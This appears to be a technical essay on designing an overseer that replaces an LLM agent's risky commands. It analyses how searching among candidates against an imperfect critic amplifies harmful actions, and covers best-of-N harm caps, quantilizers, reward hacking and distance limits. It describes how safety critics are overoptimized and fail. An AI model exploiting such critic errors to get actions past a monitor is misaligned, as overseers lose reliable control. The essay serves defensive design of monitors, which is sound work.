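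Here γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the best recorded action in the next situation is worth 5. Another action is worth 0, but the record contains no example of it, and the network estimates its value at 12. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the earlier action is 10.8, when it should be 4.5. The target for the action before that is 9.7 instead of about 4. Both earlier actions are in the record, and both now have scores more than twice their correct values. Bista explains that maximization picks out the optimistic error and repeated updates spread it.

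Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem extrapolation error, in which a network assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from its data. Even if the errors are not optimistic on average, taking the maximum favors overestimated values. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how this overestimation can compound during training. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for a recorded action can also raise the estimates for unrecorded actions, which then raise the next round of training targets.

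Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the damage on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same learning algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an expert. The agent soon began choosing actions it overrated instead of the expert's, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

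An agent that can act while it learns will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, a correction that an agent learning from a fixed record never gets. An overseer is in between because it does act, but the harm from its mistakes can appear late, and even one mistake may do too much. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) describes overestimation as a persistent problem, particularly with fixed data.

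An LLM that is only prompted to judge safety does not go through these updates, so it cannot spread errors this way. But the overseer's search can still find whatever errors the LLM makes.

### Wider searches

An overseer that plans several steps ahead selects repeatedly, and each selection is another chance to pick a plan that the critic has mistakenly scored too high. In beam search, a common method, the system keeps k partial plans, where k is the beam width. It extends each plan in k ways, scores the resulting k² candidates and keeps the best k for the next step.

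Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how wide such a search should be. Their model has n candidates, of which one is correct and the rest are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws, so the best of them gains a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The search is expected to help only while Δ exceeds this bonus, which gives a maximum useful number of candidates:

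n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

A modest improvement in the critic permits a much wider search. The limit is two candidates when Δ equals σ, eight when Δ is twice σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ.

The paper tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects, using beam widths from 1 to 4. One critic was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. The other was a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

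| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The same search helped with the better critic and had no effect or did harm with the worse one. This result fits the theory but does not test the formula closely, because Δ and σ are hard to observe and the searches with the better critic were never wide enough to do harm. The formula also errs toward predicting failure, because it assumes only one candidate is correct and counts a failure whenever any wrong candidate scores higher, even though beam search keeps several candidates.

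Search can do harm under this formula because every added candidate is wrong, whereas in this section's first calculation normal errors never made search harmful. If the share of good candidates stayed constant as the pool grew, independent normal noise could not reverse the benefit. So the losses for Llama and Mistral probably have a further cause, such as a tendency of perplexity to favor fluent but mistaken steps.

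The pessimistic assumption can still hold for an overseer. An LLM asked for thirty different ways to free disk space may list the sensible ones first and then worse ones. Each worse option gives the critic another chance to make a mistake without improving on the options already listed.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that selecting at every step can also fail because the critic discards every good plan before any is complete. They compared beam search with simply writing many full solutions, and counted how often at least one solution was correct. On fairly hard problems, beam search was ahead by 17.7 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but behind by 19.3 points when each produced 32. When they left problems of that difficulty out of the training data, the deficit grew to 25.8 points. In about 80%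 of the failed searches, the critic had discarded a valid partial solution.

The comparison makes the full solutions look somewhat better than they are, since something still has to pick the correct one out of 32. But it does give an overseer a reason not to discard plans early because of small differences in score.

### Deeper searches

Looking further ahead can make an agent play worse, even when it predicts the results of its moves correctly. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) gave a perfect simulator to agents that had already learned to play Atari games. Each agent could try out sequences of moves, see exactly what followed and apply its value function to the final situations. This search often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play, and looking just one move ahead was especially harmful.

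In the game Breakout, for example, the ball was falling to the left and the trained agent correctly gave moving left the highest value. It had nearly always moved left in such positions during training, so it had rarely experienced the situations that follow other moves. When the agent searched one move ahead, its value function overrated those unfamiliar situations, and it moved right. Across the game, the agent chose the same move with and without one-step search in only 18% of situations.

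The bias from taking the maximum grows with depth, because there are more final situations to compare. But a deeper search relies more on exact simulated rewards and less on the value function, which is why searching a single step ahead did the most damage. When Hallak and colleagues subtracted the expected bias from unfamiliar branches, scores rose with depth, and in several games they more than doubled.

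An overseer for an LLM agent has no perfect simulator for a file server, so it has to predict what each command will do, and those predictions get worse the further ahead it searches. A deeper search is therefore less likely to make up for a poor critic than it is for the Atari agents.

### Backtracking

Small errors can also build up along a plan. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes a sequence of letters and should choose *a* and *b* equally often. The critic slightly overrates every partial sequence ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the system chooses *a* about 52% of the time. Nobody would notice this over ten letters, but over 10,000 letters it produces about 5,240 *a*'s, almost five standard deviations too many.

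In another of their examples, the critic's scores lag one step behind, so a bad step lowers the score only after the next step. These scores give no guidance to a system that only moves forward, but a system that can go back could use the late warning. Their method, VGB, is based on this idea.

VGB treats planning as a random walk over partial plans. At each point, it may add a step or remove the last one. It is more likely to add steps with high probability under the base model and high scores from the critic, and its chance of removing a step depends on the score of the current partial plan. Because it samples in proportion to scores instead of taking the maximum, one inflated score has less influence.

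Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB produces finished plans with the right probabilities, whatever their length, if the critic's error on partial plans stays within a fixed factor and the system can check finished plans exactly. This requires extra computation, roughly proportional to the cube of the plan's length in the basic version. Without an exact final check, VGB is only guaranteed to give most of the desired plans a reasonable chance of appearing.

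In experiments, VGB reproduced the desired distribution better than forward-only sampling on the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote Python tests, VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths but did slightly worse on the types of data in the tests.

An overseer can backtrack while it is still planning, but it cannot undo a deletion it has already run. It will also rarely have an exact check of a finished plan, so it should expect the weaker guarantee.

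### Signs of the problem in use

The clearest sign of overoptimization is that an independent measure of the result falls while the critic's score rises. A designer can check for this by running the overseer on the same situations with 1, 3, 10 and 30 candidates, then either having people inspect the chosen actions or trying those actions on a disposable copy of the system. A second critic trained on the same data is a poor substitute because it may share the first one's errors. A growing gap between score and result is normal because of the winner's curse, so there is reason to think the search is doing harm only if the result itself gets worse.

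The margin between the two best candidates is easier to check, since doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections by perplexity on biology questions and found that the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of them. In one case, a wrong line of reasoning beat the right one by 0.009. When margins are this small, noise largely decides the outcome. Large margins don't prove safety, though, because a single huge error also produces one.

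With labeled outcomes, a designer can compare the highest-scoring candidates with the average candidate. If the top group is worse, the critic is failing on the candidates the search will select. Gui and colleagues found that this check predicted very well where reducing the number of candidates would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well, but the check also shows how much search it takes to reach the bad candidates. The spread of the scores alone gave no useful warning.

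The check has to use the critic exactly as the overseer will use it. Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the same math answers in two formats, once with the question and once without it. Results with the question were best at 64 candidates and barely declined afterwards. Results without it were best at 4 candidates, and by 256 the success rate had dropped six percentage points. Further tests suggested that the changed message format contributed to the worse results, not just the missing question.

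None of these signs can rule out a defect too rare to show up in the test. If the critic is badly wrong about the candidates it scores in the top 0.1%, an overseer with 30 candidates will pick one of them about 3% of the time, and a short trial could easily miss the defect.

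## How many alternatives to consider

The best number of candidates depends largely on how often the critic badly misjudges an action, as some made-up numbers for the server with the full disk show.

Suppose each command the LLM drafts has a 20% chance of being good (it frees space safely), a 79% chance of being useless (for instance, it clears an empty cache), and a 1% chance of being harmful (for instance, it deletes the directory full of links). The critic wrongly scores harmful commands above all others, but it always ranks good commands above useless ones.

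Best-of-N then runs a harmful command whenever at least one of its N drafts is harmful, and a useless one only when all N are useless. Otherwise it runs a good one:

chance of a good choice = 0.99^N − 0.79^N

The first term is the chance that no draft is harmful, and the second is the chance that every draft is useless. In the last column of the table, a good choice is worth 1, a useless choice or blocking is worth 0, and a harmful choice is worth -10.

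| Drafts (N) | Good | Useless | Harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 48% | 49% | 3% | 0.18 |
| 7 | 74% | 19% | 7% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 77% | 15% | 8% | −0.002 |
| 14 | 83% | 4% | 13% | −0.48 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.1% | 26% | −1.86 |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% | −5.97 |

An overseer is most likely to choose well when it considers 14 drafts, which gives it an 83% chance. But if a harmful choice does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the best number is 3, and searching through 8 or more is worse than blocking. An overseer that considers 30 drafts would do damage about a quarter of the time.

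The first few extra drafts mostly turn useless choices into good ones. Once the overseer has probably found a good command, another draft can hardly improve the choice, but it still has a 1% chance of being both harmful and chosen.

If harm were weighted at twenty times the gain, the overseer should not search at all. Even a single draft would only break even, with an average gain of 0.20 and an average loss of 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, and each further draft would make the result worse. If harm were still weighted at ten times the gain but harmful commands were ten times rarer, the best number of drafts would rise from 3 to about 14, and searching would beat blocking up to 95 drafts.

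### A cap on the harm

The example assumes the worst about the critic, which always puts harmful commands first. Best-of-N still has a limit on the damage it can do, and the limit holds for any critic. Let p be the base rate of harm, meaning the chance that one unselected draft is harmful. Best-of-N can run a harmful action only if it has drawn one. The chance of drawing at least one in N attempts is at most the sum of the chances for each attempt, so

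chance of running a harmful action ≤ N × p

The same argument works for any single action, so best-of-N makes no action more than N times as likely as it was before selection. It also limits the average harm to N times that of a single candidate, because the chosen action cannot do more damage than the total for all N candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for the probability of each action, which leads to the same cap. Let F be the chance that one draft scores no higher than a given action, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-N picks that action with probability F^N − G^N. This equals F − G, the action's original probability, times a sum of N terms that are each at most 1, so best-of-N makes the action at most N times as likely.

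In the disk example with 14 drafts, the cap is 14% and the true figure is 13%, so a critic can come close to the worst case. With 100 drafts, the cap is 100%, which rules nothing out.

The drafts do not have to be independent. Each one adds its own base rate to the sum, so riskier drafts add more. If a task agent rewrites a rejected command to get it approved, the base rate may rise with every attempt.

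The benefit of searching grows much more slowly than the cap on harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, if true values are normally distributed, the best of N candidates beats the average by at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, even with a perfect critic. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit from 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, while the cap on harm rises a hundredfold.

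The cap also multiplies when the overseer makes several choices in a row. If a particular accident requires three bad steps in a row and the overseer picks each step from ten candidates, selection could make the accident up to 1,000 times as likely. An overseer that writes multi-step replacements should therefore either consider fewer candidates per step or draw whole plans and choose once among them.

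### Distance from the reference distribution

Researchers often measure search power by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected and the reference distributions. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each action, then average over the actions that selection produces. For best-of-N,

distance ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. The bound is 0.43 for 3 candidates, 1.71 for 14 and 5.91 for 1,000.

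Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact distance, is only an upper bound, and that the true distance can be far smaller. If an LLM has just two equally likely answers, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however many drafts it makes, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of drafts. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so rare that drafts hardly ever repeat. An LLM that keeps proposing the same few cleanup commands repeats itself often, so the formula overstates how far a search has moved it.

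For rare harms, limiting the distance is also a weaker safeguard than the N-fold cap. In the disk example, a rule that only kept the distance below 1.71 would allow some selection method to run harmful commands 52% of the time, because it could use the whole allowance to make those commands more likely. Best-of-14 meets the same limit and cannot run them more than 14% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of distances for best-of-N, the Rényi divergences, which put increasing weight on the actions whose probability rose the most. A designer worried about rare disasters should limit the divergence at the extreme end of the family, where the bound becomes log N, which is the N-fold cap in another form.

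### Choosing at random among the good candidates

A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by score, instead of running the top-scoring candidate. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. Choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of a random draw from the whole distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

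A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. This multiplies each of them by 1/q, so the harm is at most 1/q times its base rate, even if every harmful action is in the top fraction. In the disk example, the top fifth consists of the 1% of all commands that are harmful and another 19% that are good, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would choose a harmful command 5% of the time.

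An overseer cannot list every possible command to find the top fifth, but it can estimate the top fifth from a sample. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyzes a simple way to do this, which is to draw N candidates and pick one at random from the top N/M. Here M corresponds to 1/q. The method makes no action more than about M times as likely as it would be in a single draw, however large N becomes.

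When the disk overseer picks at random from the top six of thirty drafts, it runs a good command 83% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time. Best-of-14 also runs a good command 83% of the time, but it runs a harmful one 13% of the time. If a harmful command counts ten times as much as a good one, the random pick has an average value of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for best-of-N at its best setting.

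A satisficer is simpler still, running the first action whose score reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people decide. If the candidates are independent draws and only a fraction q of them reach the threshold, a satisficer picks each action with the same probability as a quantilizer, because the first draw to reach the threshold is a random member of the top fraction q.

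In the disk example, suppose a satisficer accepts any draft that scores at least as well as a good command and gives up after 14 drafts. It chooses well 92% of the time and does harm 4.6% of the time, and it needs fewer than five drafts on average.

If the designer sets the threshold above the scores of the good commands, however, the satisficer rejects all of them and keeps drawing until it finds a harmful one. Limiting the number of drafts to N keeps the harm to at most N or 1/q times the base rate, whichever is smaller.

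The disk example makes both methods look better than they are, since its critic separates good commands from useless ones perfectly and all good commands are equally good. With a noisier critic, more useless candidates would pass, and picking at random would lose more value.

Whether random choice helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents in environments where some states display a false reward. An agent that picks at random among high-reward states loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt and true high-reward states are common enough. An agent that picks the highest displayed reward can lose nearly all of it. In another example, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Agents that randomize over actions, with a bias towards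 those that score well, end up in the corrupt state almost every time, whereas an agent that randomizes over states goes there half the time. An overseer should therefore group commands that have the same effect before it picks among them. Otherwise, thirty ways of writing the same bad deletion would make it much more likely to be picked than a single good alternative.

The essay *when to use quantilization* works out which assumptions favor a quantilizer. Quantilizing is the best choice if an action can be much worse than its score suggests but never much better. No other rule then offers a better guarantee, and among rules that never multiply an action's probability by more than 1/q, quantilizing gets the highest scores. If the possible losses are small enough to accept, the overseer might as well take the top-scoring action. If hidden losses and hidden gains can both be huge, even a quantilizer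 has no guarantee. The reference distribution may then do well on average only because a few great actions offset a few terrible ones, and selection could remove the great ones. An overseer's designer can avoid this problem by measuring the base rate of harm separately from benefit, so that gains can't offset harm in the measurement.

### Whether limiting the search costs too much

One objection to limiting search is that it makes a system worse at its job. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, argues that the benefits of satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to justify the lost performance. The loss would be significant, it says, because these methods restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. It adds that hardly anyone has tested them in frontier systems, so the size of the loss is still largely a matter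 of judgment.

The objection that considering fewer alternatives leads to worse actions is strong against a task agent, because the limit would affect every action it takes. An overseer's limit, however, affects only the actions it replaces. Cutting its search from 14 drafts to 3 lowers the chance of a good replacement from 83% to 48%. If the overseer replaces one action in 200, that adds fewer than two bad actions per thousand.

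This small number adds up over a long job. If a task takes 100 actions, the share of tasks without a failed replacement falls from 92% to 77%. But with 14 drafts, most failed replacements are harmful, whereas with 3, nearly all are merely useless, and the overseer can ask the administrator after a useless one. Making the critic raise fewer false alarms would reduce both these interruptions and the number of searches.

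A replacement action also has less to achieve than an ordinary one. DeepMind's objection is most convincing for tasks like drug design, where the best plan is worth far more than a decent one. When an overseer stops a bad deletion, any safe command that lets the work continue is usually enough.

The objection does apply when safe replacements are rare. If only one draft in a thousand would stop a skidding car, an overseer would need about 700 drafts for an even chance of finding one. If 1% of drafts were harmful actions that the overseer misjudged as safe, those 700 would almost certainly include several. Since a bigger search cannot fix this, the overseer needs a source that proposes the right maneuvers more often, or a recovery procedure that people have tested in advance.

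### What theory says about the best N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how best-of-N behaves with any critic whose average error is known. They measure regret, which is how far the true value of the chosen answer falls short, on average, of what some better policy would achieve. Their bound, leaving out constant factors, is

regret ≲ R·C·log(R/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

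R is the largest possible true value, and ε² is the critic's average squared error on unselected drafts. C, which measures coverage, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference distribution, averaged over the better policy's answers. In the disk example, a policy that always picked a good command would be five times as likely to give one as the LLM is in its ordinary drafts, so C is 5. The bound holds once N exceeds a multiple of C·log(R/ε).

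The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term is the damage from searching. It follows from the N-fold cap on how much selection can multiply the weight on any error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected answers is at most the square root of the product of N and the average squared error on answers drawn without selection.

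The two terms balance at about

N = (R·C·log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

If the critic's typical error ε shrinks to an eighth, the best N grows about fourfold and the regret falls to about a quarter. Poorer coverage also raises the best N, but the regret at that N is higher. Designers cannot calculate the best N from the formula, because it leaves out constants and few designers know C or ε.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that the damage is real rather than an artifact of loose analysis. For any sufficiently large N, there are problems on which best-of-N has a regret of roughly √(N·ε²). There are also problems on which its regret is at least about ε^(2/3), despite good coverage. For an ε of 0.01, that is about 0.05, while the best possible method has a regret of about 0.01. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that level by penalizing distance from the reference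 distribution.

Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method if coverage is uniform, meaning that no good answer is very rare in the reference distribution. The first term then shrinks exponentially with N, so a few candidates are enough. This is true in the disk example, where a fifth of the drafts are good. This is a reason to improve the source of candidates before drawing more of them.

Sriraman and Block dispute how much the weakness of best-of-N matters. They evaluate a method by its win rate, or how often a judge would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, apart from a logarithmic factor, though it still gets worse when N is too large. They argue that win rates fit the way people train and evaluate reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers.

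Win rate is a poor measure for a safety component, however, because it counts a destroyed project folder as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy cleanup. In the disk example, best-of-14 beats an ordinary draft 76% of the time, counting ties as half, and best-of-3 only 63% of the time. A designer who tuned the overseer by win rate would choose 14 drafts over 3, and with harm weighted tenfold, that overseer would do worse than one that blocked everything. The results of Huang and colleagues are the better guide for an overseer because they measure how bad an answer is.

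### Finding the turning point

A designer with examples of true outcomes can find the best N without knowing any of these constants. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that the average true result can change in four ways as N grows: it can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. If it improves and then declines, the point where the decline begins is called the hacking threshold. In the disk example, this threshold is 14 drafts if harm counts only as a failure, and 3 if harm is weighted at ten times the gain.

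If the third curve holds, a designer who tried only small searches would conclude that searching does harm. This curve could arise if the critic is misled by moderately suspicious commands but recognizes excellent ones. An overseer shouldn't rely on larger searches to help, since it would have to search past the harmful range and trust the critic most where its scores are highest.

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from a sample of candidates for which both the critic's score and the true result are available. It first converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. One unselected draft is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the winner of N drafts lands at u with density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. If r(u) is the average true result at percentile u, the expected result of best-of-N is the average of r(u) weighted by that density.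 HedgeTune looks for the N at which this average stops changing, which is where

∫ r(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

It solves the equation numerically and rounds the answer. The term in brackets is positive only for the highest percentiles, so the equation compares results at the top with those lower down. In the disk example, r is 0 up to the 79th percentile, 1 from there to the 99th, and 0 above that. The solution is 13.98, which rounds to 14. Setting r to −10 above the 99th percentile lowers the solution to 3.36, which rounds to 3.

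The idea of measuring the turning point goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for the truth and trained other reward models on its preferences. The HedgeTune experiments follow the same design. Small critics were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization appeared, tuning found the peak. Some critics' scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and for those the best setting was no selection at all.

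The paper separately tested a critic that was deliberately made wrong about only the answers it scored in the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a tuned method that picks at random but favors higher scores got a true result about 10% better than plain best-of-N.

HedgeTune needs true results, and many of them when harms are rare. If 1% of commands are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The estimated results would then only improve as the search grew, so the algorithm would select the largest search the designer could run. The experiments used 12,600 answers per prompt, far more than anyone will collect for one kind of server command.

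### Setting N

For an overseer that may search, a designer can set the number of candidates as follows.

1. Collect situations in which the overseer rejected an action, and group them by kind, such as deleting files or changing network settings.
2. For each kind, draw several hundred candidates without selecting among them. Run them on disposable copies of the system, have people label the results as good, useless or harmful, and record the critic's scores.
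3. Decide how many good replacements one harmful action would cancel out. Then simulate the overseer for different values of N by repeatedly drawing N labeled candidates and taking the one with the top score. If even a single candidate is worth less than the fallback, don't search.
4. Decide what chance of harm is acceptable each time the overseer intervenes, and divide it by the base rate of harm. Rule out any N above the result.
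5. Among the values that remain, take the smallest whose average value is close to the best. In the disk example, 3 and 4 drafts differ by only 0.003, so the fourth adds risk for nothing.
6. Repeat the simulation with a random pick from the top fifth or so, and use that instead if it does better.

The acceptable risk in the fourth step depends on how often the overseer will intervene. With 3 drafts and a base rate of 1%, the chance of harm is about 3% per intervention, but the chance of at least one harmful action over 100 interventions is 95%.

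### When the base rate of harm is unknown

All of these limits rely on the base rate, and a designer will often have no harmful examples to estimate it from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, raises this problem for quantilizers, asking where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also warns that increasing the amount of selection seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

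Finding no harm in a test still gives some information. If a designer checks m independent candidates and none is harmful, the base rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. After 300 clean candidates, the designer can assume a base rate of at most 1%, which in the disk example allows 3 drafts. The N-fold cap then gives the number of clean candidates needed for any search:

m = 3N / (acceptable chance of harm)

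To keep the chance of harm below 1% per intervention when searching over 3 drafts, a designer needs to test 900 ordinary, unselected drafts and find none harmful. Searching over 14 drafts raises that number to 4,200. If any tested draft is harmful, the required number rises. The tests don't depend on the critic, so the designer can replace it without repeating them, but needs to repeat them after changing the LLM or the prompt used to draft commands.

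The estimate covers only harm that the testers can recognize, and it is an average over the situations they tried. If one server in twenty has links scattered through its old directories, harmful commands could be twenty times as common there as on average. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for each prompt. Setting N by the worst group of situations in the test is therefore safer than setting it by the average.

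A designer who cannot run enough tests can instead work out how low the base rate would have to be for searching to make sense. In the disk example, even one draft is worth running only if fewer than 2% of drafts are harmful. The designer may have good reason to believe this without much testing if the command only moves log files, but not if it deletes directories on an unfamiliar server. In that case, the overseer should ask the administrator.

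## Keeping replacements close to familiar actions

A designer can also limit how far a replacement action may stray from familiar ones, with or without a limit on the number of candidates. This keeps the search among actions that the critic scores more reliably, but only if the designer measures distance from the right starting point and in a way that reflects the critic's errors. For typed commands, even defining distance is hard.

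### Distance from the last step and distance from the data

Researchers use "trust region" to mean either a limit on how much a policy may change in a single training step or a limit on how far it may end up from the data. An overseer whose critic stays fixed needs the second limit.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits how far each training step can change an agent's policy. The agent repeatedly acts for a while, estimates which actions did better than its average, and updates its policy to take those actions more often. The estimates come from situations that the old policy reached, so they become less accurate as the new policy differs more from it. TRPO therefore looks for the largest estimated improvement that keeps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit δ.

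Schulman and colleagues prove that the new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a multiple of its largest divergence from the old policy in any situation. An update that still shows a gain after this subtraction cannot make the policy worse. Subtracting the full amount would allow only tiny updates, so in practice they limit the average divergence instead. This loses the strict guarantee but usually still improves the policy.

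*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a simpler method, PPO. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes any incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is no gain from raising a good action's probability more than 20% above its old value in one update.

Both methods measure distance from the previous policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the divergence as half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A limit of 0.01 on each step's divergence therefore lets the average action move by up to 0.14 standard deviations. A hundred steps of that size in the same direction move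 it by 14 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting policy is then 100, ten thousand times the limit on one step. Steps in random directions would typically move it by only about 1.4 standard deviations, but a critic that overrates one kind of action pushes every step in the same direction.

TRPO can tolerate this movement because it collects new data after each update, so its estimates keep up with the policy. An overseer with a fixed critic doesn't update its estimates this way. The same problem can arise in a retry loop, where ten revisions can produce a command very unlike any ordinary one, even if each revision may differ only slightly from the last rejected command. The overseer should measure every revision's distance from the same fixed reference distribution.

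### Staying near recorded actions

Offline reinforcement learning methods limit how far an agent's actions can stray from those in a fixed record. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to remedy extrapolation error. BCQ uses a generative model trained to produce actions like the recorded ones. The agent draws n actions from this model, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one that the critic scores highest.

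If BCQ draws only one action and doesn't adjust it, it imitates the recorded actions. As the number of draws (n) and the size of the allowed adjustment (Φ) grow, it approaches an unrestricted search. An overseer that draws several commands from an LLM and runs the one with the highest score uses much the same method, without the adjustments.

In simulated robot tasks, BCQ was the only method tested that always matched or beat the policy that generated the data. In one set of tasks, that policy was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, so it could stay near the data without copying the expert's mistakes.

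Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, nevertheless found BCQ too restrictive. They argue that an agent should avoid actions that are rare in the data but choose freely among the rest, however often it picks each one. If the recorded policy acted almost at random, an agent that had to match its probabilities would do the same, even if the good actions were clear from the data.

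The BEAR paper's bound on performance shows a tradeoff between two terms. One grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, because the critic's errors get larger and spread during training. The other grows as the limit on policies tightens, because the limit may exclude the best policy. BEAR did better than BCQ when the data came from a mediocre policy.

On the server with the full disk, suppose the LLM proposes moving old logs to another drive in 2% of its drafts. An overseer that had to match the LLM's probabilities could rarely choose this command, while one that only excluded commands below 0.5% could choose it every time. Excluding rare commands protects against unfamiliar mistakes, but a single harmful command that made up 1% of drafts would still be allowed, and a critic that overrated it would choose it every time.

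Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the distance limit to one extra term. Their method, TD3+BC, trains a policy to maximize the average over the record of

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here, s is a recorded situation, a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's action, and Q is the critic's score. The first term rewards high scores, the second penalizes distance from the recorded action, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. Bista presents the formula as a one-line summary of the central tradeoff in offline reinforcement learning.

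TD3+BC matched the best methods of its time in less than half the training time. Fujimoto and Gu say there is no fundamental reason to prefer one distance measure over another. That may be reasonable for average performance in robot simulations, but the choice matters a great deal for rare harms.

They also found that the performance of policies from every offline method they tested, including their own, varied widely from one run to the next. A policy with a good average could still perform badly in some runs, and its results could depend on exactly when training stopped. Policies that had learned by acting in the simulator were much steadier. An overseer with a distance limit therefore still needs to be judged on its worst results as well as its average.

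### What imitation costs

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty like the one in TD3+BC can limit a policy's performance even when its critic is right. If the recorded actions are not the best ones and the penalty has any weight, training cannot converge to the best policy.

They illustrate it with a task in which an action is a point on a plane. The best action is (0, 0), but the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). The true value of an action is minus its squared distance from the best one. If the critic knows these values exactly, the formula for TD3+BC settles on

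2 / (1 + λ)

for each coordinate. With λ = 1, the policy stops halfway, at (1, 1). With λ = 3 it reaches (0.5, 0.5), and it gets to (0, 0) only if λ is infinite. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, penalties based on squared distance, KL divergence and the likelihood of the recorded actions all left the policy somewhere between the data and the best action.

Their remedy, proximal action replacement, gradually changes which actions the policy imitates. It replaces training examples, not actions that an agent is about to run. The critic always trains on the original record. When the critic's training error is not far above its recent average, the method replaces the lowest-scoring examples in the policy's training batch with actions from a slowly changing copy of the policy. The share of new examples grows during training.

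On nine datasets recorded from simulated robots, this raised TD3+BC's average score from 75.3 to 83.2, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Removing the low-scoring examples without adding new ones raised the score only to 78.7, so more than half the gain came from the new actions. Without the check on the critic's error, the error fell at first and then rose in large spikes.

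The method lets the starting point move, as TRPO does, but without collecting new data. Checking the training error reduces the danger, but a critic can have a low error on recorded actions and still misjudge new ones. The method also depends on the critic having already learned something useful. In maze tasks where TD3+BC had almost completely failed, the average score rose only from 0.2 to 1.9.

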